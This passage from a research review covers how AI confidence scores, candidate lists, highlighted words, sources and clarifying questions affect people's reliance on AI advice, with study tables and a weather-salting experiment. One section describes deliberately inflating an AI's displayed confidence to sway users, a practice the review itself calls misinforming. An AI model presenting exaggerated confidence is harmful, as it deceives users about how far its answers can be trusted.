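Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Trust rose by about 0.5 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by about 1.4 if it was wrong. The experiment doesn't show what people would have done with the answers, because nobody had to make a decision. Someone about to take the drug might have studied the score more carefully than someone rating a screenshot for a survey.

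The same researchers had earlier interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 about what "confidence" meant to them. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between these meanings during the interview.

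How people interpret a confidence percentage affects what they do with the answer. If an AI gives a drug dose with 85% confidence, someone who takes that as a 15% chance of a wrong dose has a good reason to ask a pharmacist. Someone who thinks it means 85% of the text is accurate may assume the dose is in the accurate part. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but that exactness depends on people agreeing on what the percentage measures.

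Few people seem to look for such figures. In the same study's survey of 1,000 American AI users, asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer, while searching online and reading the chatbot's sources were among the most common.

### Learning to correct a misleading score

Real models' confidence scores are often too high and sometimes too low, and most people don't notice without feedback. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify cities from photographs, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

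| Average confidence shown | Advice people adopted | Improvement in accuracy from advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (about right) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Only 29% of people using the underconfident AI and 26% of those using the overconfident one realised that its confidence scores were inaccurate. Participants accepted more wrong advice when the scores were too high and rejected more correct advice when the scores were too low. Each error lowered their accuracy by roughly 5 points.

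In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback in a practice round. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration, but their decisions did not improve significantly. They trusted both the AI's scores and its answers less, even when it was underconfident and its answers deserved more trust than its scores suggested. People with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often than before but rejected good advice more often. People with the underconfident AI still rejected too much good advice.

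People can do better when they have to work out for themselves how an AI's confidence relates to its accuracy. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant. The AI was "right" half the time, so accepting or rejecting every claim would do no better than chance.

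| The AI's scores | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Within 50 trials, people with an overconfident AI were doing as well as people with a standard one. Li and Steyvers explain how with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into a person's belief that it is right, v:

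log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The expression log(c ÷ (1 − c)) is the log-odds of c. It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. The number b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its score. Someone who takes every score at face value has a b of 0 and a w of 1.

People began with b and w both at about 0.6. By the end, those with the overconfident AI averaged a b of −1.9 and a w of about 2.8. The formula turns these averages into the following beliefs.

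| The AI's stated confidence | Belief that it is right, at the start | Belief that it is right, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 32% |
| 90% | 87% | 99% |

People had learned that this AI was probably wrong when it gave 60% confidence and almost certainly right when it gave 90%. General distrust would have made them less confident in its answers at both levels.

The model assumes that people adjust b and w after every trial by the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to describe how animals learn from rewards. The rule starts with the person's error, where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

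error = outcome − v

new b = b + (learning rate for b × error)

new w = w + (learning rate for w × error × log-odds of c)

Suppose the overconfident AI states 90% confidence and is wrong. A person with the starting values of b and w believed it had an 87% chance of being right, so the error is −0.87. In this condition, the average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so b falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and w falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The next time the AI states 90% confidence, the person believes it has a 79% chance of being right. When it states 60% confidence, the chance they give it also falls, from 70% to 60%, although they have learned nothing directly about answers at that level.

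Reversed scores were much harder to learn, since w has to become negative. In the last 20 trials, 44% of people in that condition were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the others. Their average w at the end was almost exactly zero, which means they had learned to ignore the score. That is a safe response to a misleading signal, but they had not learned that they could do better by reading it in reverse.

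The experiment made learning unusually easy. Someone who knew the rule could have judged correctly whether the AI was right 97% of the time, which corresponds to an AUROC close to 1. The stated confidence of the recent language models described earlier had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.85. With scores that noisy, a confident error is much weaker evidence that the scores are too high, so people would need more trials to find out. They would also need prompt feedback on whether the AI was right. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash may not get that feedback for weeks, or ever.

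### After a run of confident mistakes

The scores in the dot experiment followed the same pattern throughout. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when an AI's confidence scores become unreliable for a while and then recover. In a betting game of 60 rounds, participants saw a question, an AI's answer and its confidence. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision and then found out whether they were right. The researchers invented the questions so that nobody could look up the answers.

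For one group, the AI's confidence scores were informative in every round. A second group had ten such rounds, then five in which the AI was wrong with a confidence of at least 70%, then 45 more informative rounds. The second group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first, and made the right decision 78% of the time instead of 89%. A third group saw five correct answers with a confidence of 40% or less. Its bets also fell, but by less.

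In a follow-up, the damage grew with the number of confident errors people saw. Those who saw none earned an average of 207 cents over the later rounds, compared with 188 for those who saw one, 158 for five and 118 for nine. By the final rounds, people who had seen five errors could again use the scores to judge the AI almost as well as those who had seen none (90% against 92%), but they were still less willing to act on the scores, betting an average of 5.3 cents instead of 6.8.

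Some of this caution was reasonable. Someone who has seen five confident mistakes in 15 rounds can't know that the mistakes will stop, and a few good answers shouldn't fully restore their trust. The learning rule suggests that trust recovers slowly because confident errors lower people's baseline trust in everything the AI says, and people then rebuild that trust one answer at a time.

These results fit with the dot experiment if people learn a mental model of a particular AI. With practice, they can correct for a score that is always too high by the same amount. But if the score's meaning changes, because the subject is different or the company has updated the AI, they will still apply the old correction.

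### When an accurate score is not the most useful one

If people respond to confidence scores in predictable but imperfect ways, a developer could adjust the scores to compensate. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes. The advice was right at least about 80% of the time, and its confidence was roughly calibrated. Participants were told that the advice came from an AI, though it was an average of other people's answers, and they received no feedback.

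People left their answers unchanged after about half of the advice. The researchers built a model of when people moved and by how much, and used it to find the scores that would make final answers most accurate. The solution was to exaggerate:

log-odds of score shown = α × log-odds of true score + β

If α and β are both 1, for example, a true score of 60% would appear as 80%, and no recommendation would appear with less than 73% confidence.

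Exaggerated scores improved people's accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with participants in Britain, accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for the paintings and 1.7 points higher for the cities than with the original scores. The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate. On the paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for people working alone.

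The reason may be that people followed good advice more often, without getting better at spotting its mistakes. When the adviser is less accurate, exaggerated confidence can make its advice less helpful. In a study by Li and colleagues, the AI was right 70% of the time, and people gained less from its advice when it was overconfident than when it was calibrated.

A more fundamental problem is that an AI's scores can be perfectly calibrated and still prevent a sensible person from making the best decisions, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. By "sensible" they mean that someone who would act on a score of 60% would also act on 70% if their own view of the case were the same.

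Suppose, in the red rash example, that the AI sees only a photograph and is more confident of ringworm when the ring is clearer. The person also knows whether they have recently walked through long grass, where ticks live. If they have, they doubt that it's ringworm, and a clear ring should make them doubt it more because the rash could be from Lyme disease. The invented figures below show how many cases turn out to be ringworm.

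| | Faint ring, AI says 60% | Clear ring, AI says 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Person doubts it is ringworm | 24 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Person thinks it is ringworm | 36 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| All cases | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The bottom row shows that the AI is perfectly calibrated. The best policy is to treat every case as ringworm except when the person is doubtful and the AI's score is 70%. That gives the right decision in 146 of the 200 cases. But doubtful people would have to follow the AI at 60% and ignore it at 70%, which nobody would do without seeing this table. If people treat higher scores as stronger evidence, the best they can do is ignore the AI and go with their own view, which gives the right decision in 138 cases.

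Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose asking for the person's own confidence first, then calibrating the AI's scores separately for each level of it. People who doubted that they were looking at ringworm would see 60% for a faint ring and 30% for a clear one, while people who already suspected ringworm would see 60% for a faint ring and 97% for a clear one. Anyone who then acted on scores above 50% would make all 146 right decisions. The researchers call scores with this property human-aligned. To produce them, a developer needs records of what people believed before they saw the AI's advice and of who turned out to be right.

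Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for evidence in data that Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected on the same four kinds of task. People helped by the AI outperformed the AI alone only at recognising cities, the task where its scores were best aligned with people's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that this can't establish that alignment caused the better performance, because the four tasks differ in many other ways.

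Two years later, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested this directly in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red or black, and could change their guess after seeing an AI's calibrated estimate. The researchers controlled alignment by biasing which cards players saw. Players whose first guess was the worse bet switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the well-aligned groups than in the poorly aligned group.

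The bias makes that comparison harder to interpret, because the groups differed in their own evidence as well as in alignment. A cleaner test kept the cards the same and corrected the AI's scores by the method described above. The correction reduced the worst misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12, but players chose the better colour only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for any improvement was weak among players who started with the worse guess. The theory is convincing about what can go wrong with calibrated scores, but the only experiment on correcting them found a modest benefit.

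The best confidence score to show also depends on whether the person will have the AI next time. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time and were then tested without it. During practice, some saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy, some saw corrected probabilities, and some saw only its yes-or-no verdicts.

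Only the overcautious probabilities improved people's calibration. The average calibration error of the group that saw them fell from 0.063 to 0.041 (0 is perfect), while the other groups hardly changed. The novices had started out far too confident, giving extreme answers almost half the time. A well-calibrated AI with 94% accuracy also has to give extreme answers, so its scores were a poor model for them to copy. The group that saw the overcautious scores did not become better than the others at recognising the cells, so it had mainly learned to be less certain. That is useful for a trainee, but the corrected scores would have been more informative for someone making decisions with the AI's help.

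### The case against adjusting the score

A developer who shows 80% when the evidence supports 60% is misinforming the user. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead people and say it isn't suitable for practical use. An accurate score can also mislead people if they habitually give it too little weight, which is a reason to exaggerate if what matters is the belief they end up with. But people read scores differently, so an exaggeration that corrects the average reader's mistake will deceive anyone who takes the number literally, including a careful user who weighs it against the consequences of a mistake.

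Exaggerating confidence may also stop working once people have experience of it. The adjustment that Vodrahalli and colleagues used has the same mathematical form as the correction that people learned in the dot experiment, so users who get enough feedback could learn to undo it. The developer would then have a misleading score and no benefit. Vodrahalli and colleagues could not have observed this because their participants never found out whether the advice was right.

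Human-aligned scores largely avoid the objection because they are still calibrated. In the example, 12 of the 40 rashes marked 30% are ringworm. Two people with identical photographs would see different percentages, but that is legitimate when they know different things. However, the AI's score already includes the person's own doubt, so someone who reads 30% as an independent second opinion and adds their doubt again will end up too sceptical.

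A developer who believes that people undervalue an accurate AI could instead leave the score unchanged and tell them how often people who overruled the AI were right. This would be honest and would address the mistake directly, but none of these experiments tested it.

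## Partial answers, candidate lists and marked passages

Unlike a single percentage, candidate lists show readers what else the answer could be, and marked passages show them which parts are uncertain. Both also make more work for readers, who must choose between the candidates or check the marked words.

### How conformal prediction builds a list

A chatbot that lists three possible diagnoses usually has no rule for stopping at three. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that provides one. The developer picks a target, such as 80%, and the method produces lists that contain the right answer at least that often. The lists are usually short when the AI is confident and long when it is unsure. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard version, which works with any AI that gives each possible answer a probability.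 For an AI that diagnoses rashes from photographs, the steps would be:

1. Choose a score. The usual one is 1 minus the probability that the AI gives a diagnosis, so a high score means a poor fit.
2. Collect a calibration set of cases with known diagnoses, and note the score of the right diagnosis in each. Suppose nine cases give scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.90.
3. Find the quantile that serves as the threshold. With n cases and a permitted error rate of α, it is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-lowest score is 0.75.
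4. Build the candidate set for each new rash from every diagnosis that scores 0.75 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 25%.

If the AI gives a new rash a 50% chance of being ringworm, 30% eczema, 15% Lyme disease and 5% something else, the list is "ringworm or eczema". If it gives ringworm 90%, the list is just "ringworm".

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. The right diagnosis for the new rash also has a score, and if the new case comes from the same source as the other nine, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the right diagnosis is on the list. The argument does not require the AI's probabilities to be accurate. A poor AI also meets the target, but it needs longer lists.

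### What the guarantee leaves out

The list for the uncertain rash omits Lyme disease, the diagnosis the person most needs to hear about. Raising the target to 90% would move the threshold to the ninth score, 0.90, and the list would then include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 10%, including Lyme disease. But the standard method doesn't account for which omissions are dangerous. If the AI put the probability of Lyme disease at 9%, even the longer list would omit it, although 2% was enough to make a visit to the doctor worthwhile in the cost–loss example.

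The 80% is also an average over many cases. Suppose 80 of 100 rashes are clear and 20 are unclear, and the lists include the right diagnosis for 72 of the clear ones but only 8 of the unclear ones. Overall coverage is 80%, but for unclear rashes it is 40%. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold within particular groups, such as the cases that produce long lists. It also does not apply when new cases differ from the calibration set. Calibrating on nine cases from the winter, when few people pick up ticks, would not guarantee 80% coverage for rashes in summer.

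A bare list also doesn't show which candidate is more likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use such a list is "underdefined", whereas decision theory gives clear instructions for using calibrated probabilities. The list "ringworm or eczema" doesn't help a person choose between antifungal and steroid cream unless they know something that favours one diagnosis. The developer could print probabilities beside the candidates, but if those probabilities were reliable, the list would add little.

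### When a list beats a single answer

Cresswell and colleagues tested conformal lists on 450 people. Participants named objects in photographs that appeared for about a fifth of a second, identified emotions in Reddit comments, or classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. A third had no help, a third always saw the AI's three most likely answers, and a third saw conformal lists. The researchers set both kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often, and told participants how often.

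| Task | AI's top answer is right | Conformal list contains the right answer | Average length of conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

On all three tasks, people did better with conformal lists than with lists that always had three candidates or with no help. On the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with three candidates.

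The improvement was largest when the conformal list had only one item and was therefore a plain answer. Much of the benefit may have come from leaving out alternatives when the AI was confident. A stronger AI made conformal lists much more helpful for naming objects, mainly because it produced more lists with a single item. It helped less when people always saw three candidates, since they still had to choose among them.

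Longer lists seem to help less. When the researchers used a less efficient procedure that raised the average list length for emotions from 2.49 to 2.77, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, a drop small enough to be chance. In both versions people did worse on cases with longer lists, but people without help also found those cases harder, so list length is only part of the reason.

None of the participants saw the AI's top answer alone, so the trial doesn't show that a list is better than a single answer. On two of the tasks, a list may well have been worse. The AI's top answer for emotions was right 67.2% of the time, so someone who always copied it would have beaten the average person with a list by 8 points. People with lists outperformed the AI at naming objects, though not every kind of object. When the AI was bad at recognising an object, such as a bandage or a battery, its lists tended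 to make people less accurate than they were without help.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) did include a single answer among the kinds of help it tested. Its 600 participants each labelled 16 images, with no help, the AI's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal list. The top answer and the top ten were shown with the AI's probabilities, but the conformal list was not. Some images were ordinary photographs. The researchers had distorted the rest with effects such as blur, snow and frost, which made the AI's top answer much less reliable.

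On easy images, conformal lists were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. On distorted images they gave people some advantage, especially when they were short. This makes sense if people are better at recognising the right label than at thinking of it. The alternatives are a distraction when the AI's first choice is probably right, but when it is probably wrong, a short list can help people spot the right label, as long as they can still make out enough of the picture.

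A high coverage target can also produce lists too long to be useful. With a target of 95%, about one in 20 of the undistorted images in Zhang and colleagues' pool had a list of more than 100 labels. Readers learn little more from a list that long than from an abstention, and they need much more time to read it.

Both trials used tasks that ordinary people can do to some extent. A person who can't tell ringworm from eczema can't pick the right one from a list of the two, so the list is mainly useful to them as a reason to ask someone who can.

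### Limiting people to the list

If a list nearly always contains the right answer, a system could accept only answers on the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), collecting 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who labelled images. People who had to choose from the list did better than people who could ignore it. Shorter lists also led to more right answers, as in the other trials.

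The restriction works because people often choose an answer outside the list when the right one is on it. Suppose a list omits the right answer in 5 of 100 cases, and a person working alone would have got 3 of those 5 right. Forcing them to choose from the list makes them get those 3 wrong. They still get more answers right overall if, in more than three of the other 95 cases, the restriction leads them to replace a wrong answer from outside the list with the right one.

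The three lost answers are a different kind of error, however, because the system caused them. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) found that such systems always cause some harm of this kind unless the list includes every possible answer, and that designers must trade this harm off against accuracy. A patient whose doctor recognised Lyme disease but could not select it would have good reason to object, even if the restriction improved diagnoses on average.

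Cresswell and colleagues' participants were free to choose an object outside the conformal list. They did so 5% of the time, about as often as the right answer was missing from the list (6%). But they knew the list's error rate, so they may have matched it without knowing which lists were wrong.

### Marks on doubtful steps and words

When the AI in the respiratory-failure experiment was uncertain about one condition, it left that score blank. A system can instead show the doubtful part of an answer and mark it as uncertain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang compared three ways of marking it. They gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with replies from GPT-4o mini, half of which were right. Participants could follow links in the replies or search the web.

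One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and a second saw one score for the whole reply. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score on each. A fourth saw red shading on words that the model had given a low probability as it wrote.

| Uncertainty shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
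| One score for the reply | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading doubtful words raised people's overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. They accepted about 6 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers, so they became more willing to accept answers without becoming noticeably better at judging them. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Perhaps the unshaded words reassured people.

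The step scores did not change agreement, but they reduced outside checking. People clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The researchers suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability, so they felt less need to look elsewhere. That could be dangerous, because the scores came from the same model as the answer.

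The data on web searches are more encouraging. People with step scores searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong, about as often as people without scores searched overall, but on only 15.7% of those it got right. They seem to have cut back mainly where a search was unnecessary. Their accuracy was no higher, but these questions were hard to settle with a search. One participant who felt very confident and reported checking carefully got half of them wrong.

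The experiment can't separate the effect of marking smaller pieces of text from the effects of the displays themselves. The step scores were the model's own estimates and came in a diagram, while the shading came from word probabilities, which are a poor guide to whether a statement is true. A model choosing between "usually" and "often" will give each a fairly low probability, although either would be correct, and it may give a wrong date a high one.

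Some doubts can't be tied to a single word. When Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to highlight whatever seemed uncertain in long AI replies, the participants marked everything from single dates to whole paragraphs. One person noticed that a reply described an object as first detected in 1968 after mentioning an observation in 1054. Shading either date would not have explained the problem. Mei and colleagues' system, U-Lens, groups doubtful material into passages to inspect, ranks them by priority, and adds reasons for doubt and possible next steps. In a test with 18 people, it made checking more efficient and less tiring than confidence marks alone, though a test that small can show only that the approach is promising.

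### Disclaimers, highlighting and implied answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that word marking had the opposite effect on agreement. They recruited 400 people to answer two logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimate how many beans were in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers supplied good and bad advice equally often.

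A control group saw ordinary advice. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer that they should verify it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. A fourth group saw advice that only implied the answer. On the logic questions, it gave reasons for an option without naming it, and on the jars, it left out the last step of the calculation. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when their first answer differed from the advice.

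| Version | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to follow less of the right advice. Only the disclaimer clearly improved appropriate reliance, from 1.17 to 1.62. Bo and colleagues calculated this as the share of right advice that people followed divided by the share of wrong advice they followed. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

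Oddly, the best result came from a disclaimer that was identical on every reply and so gave no information about which advice was wrong. Like the randomly placed "I'm not sure", it may have worked by making people think again. Thinking again can help with a logic question, which contains everything needed to check the answer. The disclaimer brought no clear improvement with the photograph of a jar, which doesn't contain enough information to check the answer.

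The disclaimer's success on the logic questions could also be a fluke. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio with the control group's 12 times, once for each version on the logic questions and three times for each on the jars, using different definitions of following advice. Only this improvement was significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.04). In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they considered. In one of the studies they cite, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail looked more promising, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

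Implied answers required people to work out more for themselves, and in the jar task many did not. The share who moved at all towards a good estimate fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards a bad one fell from 85% to 57%. People given highlighted words were less likely to adopt a good estimate in full (30%, compared with 47%). They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did, and felt less confident with it.

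Highlighting doubtful words made people more accepting of medical answers and more wary of advice on logic. One possible reason is that Bo and colleagues' participants, in the logic experiment, had already committed to an answer they could fall back on, whereas the medical participants had no answer of their own and could search for one. Neither experiment found that highlighting words made people more accurate.

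### Sources and visible contradictions

A reply can also help readers resolve a doubt themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied two features that can do this, links to sources and contradictions that a careful reader can spot. They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions about obscure facts, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered half the questions correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

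The first two columns below show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two show the accuracy these rates imply for AIs of different quality.

| Added to the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
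| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People accepted Theta's bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and, if anything, increased agreement with right ones, even though Theta expressed no doubt.

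Adding an explanation to the sources made people accept more right answers, but also more wrong ones. If people responded the same way to other AIs, sources with an explanation would give more right answers than sources alone whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Sources alone might still be the better choice when a mistake would be as serious as a wrong drug dose.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and only 45 opened one in each of the four replies that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw sources but did not open them. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even after clicking, people accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

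Sources also made people more confident in their answers, including when Theta was wrong. Readers who never open the links may therefore take them as a sign of quality, much as source icons drew more initial trust than percentages did in *When Should I Trust This?*. Kim and colleagues' results apply only to sources worth reading. If the links were irrelevant or invented, they would be a misleading sign of quality, and opening them would not help.

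Contradictions within an explanation did a little more to reduce agreement with wrong answers. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

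The contradictions arose by chance and involved only three questions, so those questions may have been easier to get right. Seven in ten people also missed the contradiction or accepted the answer anyway. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. Unlike shading based on word probabilities, the highlights would mark a problem that readers can confirm just by reading the reply.

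Hedging might lead more people to open the sources. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave people quiz answers with a citation that either supported the answer or was irrelevant to it. Adding "I'm not sure" raised the share of citations that people opened from 30% to 70%. After opening one, they accepted the answer 58% of the time if the citation supported it and 16% if it didn't. Only six people took part, so the result is little more than a reason to run a proper experiment. That experiment would also need to measure accuracy, because an answer with an irrelevant citation can still be right.

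### Asking before answering

An AI that lacks a detail, such as whether a person with a rash has recently walked through long grass, can ask for it. But Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that such questions can make people less careful with the answer that follows.

The 180 participants each faced three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment, with a list of requirements that the AI's plan had to meet. For half the participants, the AI first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers. One of the three plans met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. In the smart-lock task, for example, the AI might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves and follow the answer, but recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive when the person needed it within one.

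| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People accepted more plans, both correct and faulty, after answering questions. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty plans hardly changed (22 points without questions and 24 with them), so people had become less cautious but were about as good at finding faults as before. They felt the AI understood them better and saw less need to double-check its work, but they did not report trusting it more.

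The effect was strongest for the topics the AI had asked about. People accepted 60% of plans with a fault in one of those topics, compared with 43% of plans with a fault elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues think answering a question may make people feel that the matter is settled. Alternatively, people may look less critically at a paragraph that reflects their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the AI always used the answers people gave.

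Accepting more plans was partly justified, since the plans fit people's preferences better. The share of cases in which people asked for a change because of a preference fell from 19% to 11%. But the researchers held the number of faulty plans constant, so the questions could not make the AI more accurate, as good questions should. At these acceptance rates, questions would have to prevent a quarter of the AI's errors to keep people from accepting more errors than they would without questions. For a rash, a question about long grass might easily do that, but a question about whether the person prefers a cream or a tablet would not.

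## High-stakes decisions and expert users

Most of the people in the experiments so far were members of the public who lost little by being wrong. When a mistake could kill someone or lose a large sum of money, even a small chance of one may justify a precaution. So besides knowing which answer is most likely, people have to judge whether the remaining risk is large enough to act on, sometimes within minutes. Experts also have to weigh the AI's advice against their own judgement. Outside AI, psychologists have tested such decisions most thoroughly with weather warnings.

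### Salting the roads

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, studied whether people decide better when a forecast includes a probability. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes this line of experiments in detail. Students played the manager of a company that kept a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 simulated winter nights, they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. By the cost–loss rule, salting saves money on average when the chance of freezing is above one in six, about 17%. Students who managed their virtual budget well earned a few real dollars.

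Everyone saw a forecast temperature, and one group saw only that. A second group also saw the percentage chance of freezing, and a third saw the same chance as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth got a recommendation that followed the 17% rule exactly. The average forecast error was about 3°F in one half of the experiment and 6.5°F in the other.

The table shows how much more people spent per night than the best possible policy would have cost. LeClerc calculated this from the chance of freezing each night, which removes the effect of luck.

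| Forecast | Accurate half | Inaccurate half | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| With a recommendation | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| With a percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| With days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

People who saw a probability in either form made better decisions than people who saw only a temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. The benefit was largest when the forecasts were poor. Both halves used the same forecast temperatures, mostly a little above freezing, so larger errors made a freeze more likely. On a set of nights when salting was the right choice in both halves, people without a probability salted less often once the forecasts became inaccurate (58%, down from 63%), while people with one salted more often (72%, up from 64%).

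These figures come from the 150 students who saw the accurate forecasts first. Among the 134 who saw the inaccurate ones first, the format made no significant difference. Giving a probability may therefore help a source that starts out accurate keep people's trust when its forecasts get worse, but do little for a source that starts out inaccurate.

Following the recommendation every night would have produced the best possible result, but people did no better with it than with the temperature alone. In the accurate half, the recommendation was to salt on 42 of 60 nights, and there was no freeze on 25 of those. People followed it for three nights on average before giving up.

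### Small risks that are still worth acting on

Seeing the chance of freezing made people's decisions worse on some nights. When it was between 17% and 23%, salting was the right choice, but people who saw the probability salted less often than those who didn't. Of the 155 people who saw one, only two reported comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. Those in the percentage group who named a cut-off put it at 31% on average, almost twice the correct figure. The probability helped people see which nights were riskier, but hardly anyone worked out how much risk justified salting.

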